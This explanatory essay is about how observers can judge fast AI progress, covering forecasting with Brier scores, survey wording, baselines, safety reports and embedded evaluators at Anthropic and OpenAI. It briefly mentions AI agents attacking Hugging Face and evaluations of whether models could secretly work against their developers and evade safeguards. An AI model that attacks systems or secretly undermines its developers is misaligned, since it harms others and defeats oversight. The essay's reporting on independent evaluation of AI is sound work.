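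The wording of expert surveys can also mislead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel whose experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. According to FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's first results suggested that experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast they would come. FRI later corrected its description of one result. It had asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, but had presented the answers as the probability of each scenario.

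The average expected share and the single most likely result can be very different. Suppose every expert thinks slow progress has a 60 percent chance and expects the whole panel to agree once the outcome is known. An expert who reports the average expected share will answer 60 percent, but one who reports the most likely result will answer 100 percent. Readers who took the second answer as a probability would think experts had ruled out rapid progress, when they had given faster progress a 40 percent chance.

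## What helps an observer keep perspective during fast change?

Several habits can help people judge fast change more accurately. Each corrects a particular error, and most require writing something down before the outcome is clear.

### Predictions with dates and probabilities

In *Import AI 458*, the text of a lecture he gave at Oxford on 20 May 2026, Jack Clark gave dates for three developments he expected. In April 2027, a team of people and an AI system would make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize. In November 2027, companies that run without people would be earning tens of millions of dollars. In December 2028, AI systems would be able to design their own successors.

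Clark's claims are easier to check than most because they have dates. But he gave no probabilities, so it is unclear whether he would be surprised if half of them failed. Nobel committees often wait decades to honour a discovery, so it may take years to know whether the first prediction was right. Another prediction, that AI in November 2026 would be "highly relevant" to progress in biology and to the risk of bioweapons, has already come due. People can argue about that one indefinitely because Clark didn't define "highly relevant".

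Forecasters who do give probabilities can use the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Suppose someone gives a 90 percent chance to each of ten statements that AI will do a certain thing by a certain date, and seven come true. Each correct prediction scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who had said 50 percent every time would have the same score, and someone who had said 70 percent would have 0.21. The record also shows that this person expected too much too soon, because they expected nine of the ten events and only seven happened.

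Writing forecasts down helps observers check what they expected, because memory can distort it. In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards, the students tended to remember their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. There is less evidence that keeping score makes people better forecasters. In a forecasting contest that Welton Chang and colleagues described in 2016, brief training in probability improved accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6 to 11 percent. But both trained and untrained participants received scores, so this result doesn't show whether scoring itself helped.

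Ten predictions are too few to separate skill from luck. If each event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who gives all ten 90 percent still has about a 15 percent chance of outscoring one who gives them all 70 percent. Predictions about AI often depend on the same trend, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and ten of them may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. The AI Futures Project usefully graded its scenario *AI 2027* against events, but one scenario can't show whether the group gives sensible probabilities.

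### A fixed date and a record from that date

People tend to remember the past as more like the present than it was. The political scientist Gregory Markus compared the opinions Americans gave interviewers on political issues in 1973 with what the same people, in 1982, remembered having thought. On most issues, their memories were closer to their 1982 opinions than to their original answers. Someone trying to remember how they worked before ChatGPT may make the same mistake, so something written or filmed at the time is a better guide.

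Clark came across such a comparison by accident. He went on paternity leave in November 2025 and returned to Anthropic in late February. While he was away, the company released Claude Opus 4.6, and some of his colleagues stopped writing code and instead gave the work to the model and checked the results. Clark had tried the model at home and knew it was good, but hadn't guessed how much it had changed the office. He was in much the same position as the returning traveller Lord Liverpool imagined in 1822.

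Observers can keep perspective by recording details of life now, such as what a lawyer charges to check a contract, how long patients wait for a scan, and which tasks a new employee does in the first month. They can then compare each later year with that record instead of with the year before, so their starting point stays the same.

A comparison over time depends on which items it includes. In his lecture, Clark lists how he used AI at different times, from checking for typos in the summer of 2023 to writing a character's speech for his fiction in May 2026. A list of AI uses will naturally show AI taking up more of his life. A diary of whole days would also show what stayed the same. The US government has collected such diaries since 2003 through the American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did the previous day. But the survey records someone who works with a chatbot all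 morning simply as working, so it can miss changes in how people do the same activity.

The starting date matters too. A comparison with 2020 would mix the effects of AI with those of the end of the pandemic. Using two or three starting dates makes it easier to notice when the result depends on which one is chosen.

### The same question, asked again

AI use by firms appeared to jump because the US Census Bureau changed its survey questions, which shows why consistent questions matter. If the bureau had asked a random half of the firms the old question and the other half the new one for a few months, analysts could have separated the effect of the wording from real growth.

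Suppose 10 percent of firms say yes to the old question and 16 percent say yes to the new one in the same two weeks. The wording then accounts for the 6-point difference. If 18 percent say yes to the new question two months later, use has grown by 2 points, not 8. METR similarly retested GPT-4 when it revised the tasks behind its time horizons, and the estimate fell from 5 minutes to 4. Comparing a newer model's result on the revised tasks with the old 5-minute estimate would understate the growth by a fifth.

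Comparing an old and a new survey method over the same period can mislead if each is used on a different group. Before the US government introduced a new questionnaire for its monthly employment survey in 1994, it tested the questions on a separate group of households for 18 months. Unemployment seemed to be about half a percentage point higher with the new questions. Later analysis found that the questions had made little difference to the overall rate and that much of the gap came from using a separate sample. Randomly splitting one sample between the two methods avoids this problem.

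An unchanged question may also become less suitable as the world changes. The Census Bureau's original question, for example, would have kept missing firms that used AI only for accounting. People may also stop noticing AI once it is built into their ordinary software, so answers to the same question could suggest that use was levelling off while it was still growing.

### Four records for one technology

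Even a consistent data series can mislead an observer who treats it as a measure of something else. An observer can avoid this by keeping separate records of what AI can do, which of its discoveries people have checked, how much people use it, and what has changed as a result. The table applies this approach to writing software.

| Record | Recent figure | What a reader of this row alone might wrongly conclude |
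|---|---|---|
| Capability | Claude Mythos Preview has a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours in METR's tests | AI can do most of a programmer's job |
| Checked discovery | Claude Opus 4.8 made an already fast program for training a language model about 1.5 percent faster | AI barely helps with AI research |
| Use | Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years | Programmers everywhere are ten times as productive |
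| Social effect | AI raised software releases by 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads | Programmers' work has hardly changed |

The four figures come from different groups of people and models, so dividing one by another would be meaningless. The record is still useful for deciding what to investigate next. For example, the amount of code has increased without a similar increase in software for users, so an observer could ask where the extra code goes.

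Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has considered how much faster coding could raise output at Anthropic. If programmers there spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still required the same amount of that work, faster coding could at most double their output. Anthropic's increase is much larger, so its researchers either do the other work faster too or write code that would not have been worth the effort before. One commenter on Kwa's post described the second possibility on their own team, which could test more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before.

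### Reports that appear more often

About 100 experts reviewed research on advanced AI for the International AI Safety Report, with the support of 30 countries. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and covered research up to early December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced much better test results with a new model, o3, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, had to add a note about them.

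Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues on the International AI Safety Report decided that a yearly report could not keep up with AI's progress, so they began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, a month later, covered safeguards.

Frequent updates to a report help most with tracking AI capabilities and much less with slower changes in society. Suppose a yearly report stops collecting evidence two months before publication. Just before the next edition, its evidence is 14 months old, and a quantity that doubles every four months will have grown 11-fold. If the report is instead updated every four months and each update takes one month to write, the evidence is never more than five months old, and the quantity will have grown at most 2.4-fold. The share of American firms that use AI has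 recently grown at a pace that would double it in about 21 months, so more frequent updates would reduce the unreported growth only from 1.6-fold to 1.2-fold.

The frequent updates are shallower than the yearly edition because a few months is too short to review the whole field again. They also rely more on companies' own announcements, since independent researchers have had little time to repeat the tests. Readers of the updates may mistake one unusual result for a trend, as happened with the economists' faster rule for estimating productivity. The yearly edition remains useful for correcting such mistakes.

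### Evaluators inside the companies

Even outsiders who read every report can be months behind, because AI companies use their best models before releasing them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

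METR's 11-week study at Anthropic, which began before these promises and was separate from them, shows how much access can matter. METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as ETV Bharat reported. Readers of the public report would therefore have underestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions still prevent them from checking METR's conclusion themselves.

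Anthropic and OpenAI initially wanted more control over what evaluators could publish. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

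On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious people or competitors, so the company prefers to show it to evaluators who then publish their conclusions.

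Anthropic gives its other evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

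OpenAI followed on 16 November with four research organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each will do.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, who may freely talk only to approved staff |
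| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access, which starts in early December, is "not comparable" to an employee's. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time.

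The limits on conversations with employees matter because employees often know about problems that nobody thought to ask about. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work essential. Readers can then tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening, but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

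OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it means the public learns about problems later.

Even full access would leave evaluators with too much to read. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results often left out key details or were wrong. Longer visits would help, but evaluators can't learn from inside an AI company how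 much life has changed elsewhere.

### What one insider's account can show

Clark's Oxford lecture is partly about what it feels like to see so much change at once. He asked, "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?" He said he feels vertigo when he looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, because he knows which achievements its rising lines represent.

Clark's most detailed example comes from his newsletter, where he has summarised AI research for almost ten years. He asked an AI system to collect data from the archive and plot them. When he asked for 20 more graphs, it read a few hundred papers, and some of the graphs it returned were based on research he had never seen. The system did in minutes what would once have taken him weeks. He was thrilled, and felt that it was a much faster version of himself.

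Clark also said the way people worked at Anthropic changed radically every three or four months. Staff had begun to mark how much of a document Claude had written and how much of it they endorsed. They spent more of their effort testing code and keeping track of what the AI agents were doing. In one experiment, a single researcher directed nine agents that did the research.

This kind of testimony is good evidence that something is happening in at least one place. It can also reveal changes that surveys don't cover, such as employees labelling which thoughts are their own. Clark said all this publicly in May, so nobody in 2030 will have to rely on his memory of it.

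Clark's account can't establish how large the change is. He said Anthropic felt like a company of 40,000 people instead of 4,000. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both could be true, because more workers don't speed up work that has to wait for computers or decisions. But someone who used the tenfold feeling to measure progress would greatly overestimate it.

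The graphs raise a similar problem. If making them by hand would have taken Clark 120 hours and the AI system needs five minutes, the system is 1,440 times as fast. But if he also spends ten hours reading the sources and checking the results, the whole job is only about 12 times as fast. That still saves a huge amount of time, but the lower figure is much closer to what he would notice over a year.

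Collecting more testimony does not necessarily solve this, and METR had already found a survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence. Colleagues may share the same tools, hopes and reasons to exaggerate, so their answers can agree without being accurate.

Clark is also an unusual user, because few people have a ten-year archive to give an AI system or can try the newest models first. He thinks much of the world is in denial about what AI can do, but people who say their workplace has barely changed may be right. He challenges sceptics to "Tell me how the world stays normal", but being unable to imagine an ordinary life in 2030 is only weak evidence against it. Growth continued for two centuries after 1817, though people at the time could not have explained how it would.

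### Plans for fast and slow progress

People often have to act before better evidence arrives. In the post that criticised forecasters for updating late, Mowshowitz advises them to prepare both for superintelligence in 2027 and for the possibility that it takes much longer. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than the fast case allows, and equally bad if it has no fallback when 2027 passes without a breakthrough. He points out that small differences in how quickly an exponential trend accelerates can greatly change when it reaches a given level.

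Preparing for both sudden and slow change costs more than preparing for one. Suppose a labour ministry can spend $2 billion on a system to pay emergency benefits to millions of people, which would prevent $20 billion of harm if AI suddenly replaced many workers. It can also spend $3 billion on training courses, which would prevent $10 billion of harm if change came slowly. Neither measure helps in the other case. The table shows the cost of preparation plus the remaining harm, in billions of dollars.

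| Preparation | Total if progress is fast | Total if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| Benefits system only | 2 | 12 |
| Training only | 23 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

If the chance of fast progress is p, the expected total is 12 − 10p with only the benefits system and 3 + 20p with only the training. With both, the expected total is always 5, which is the lowest when p is between 10 and 70 percent. An official who puts the chance at 20 percent and another who puts it at 60 percent can therefore support the same budget without first settling their disagreement about AI.

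The range depends on how much the preparations cost. If each cost more than half of the harm it prevented, doing both would never be the best choice. Some options also can't be combined, such as starting a four-year degree and going straight to work. Then it helps to choose options that are easy to reverse, and to write down in advance which evidence would justify changing the decision.

Mowshowitz knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so he wants more time. Clark told his Oxford audience that a slowdown would probably be good if countries and companies could coordinate it, but he saw them racing one another instead. A slowdown would also delay medicines and other benefits, and people would gain little in return if progress was going to slow down anyway.
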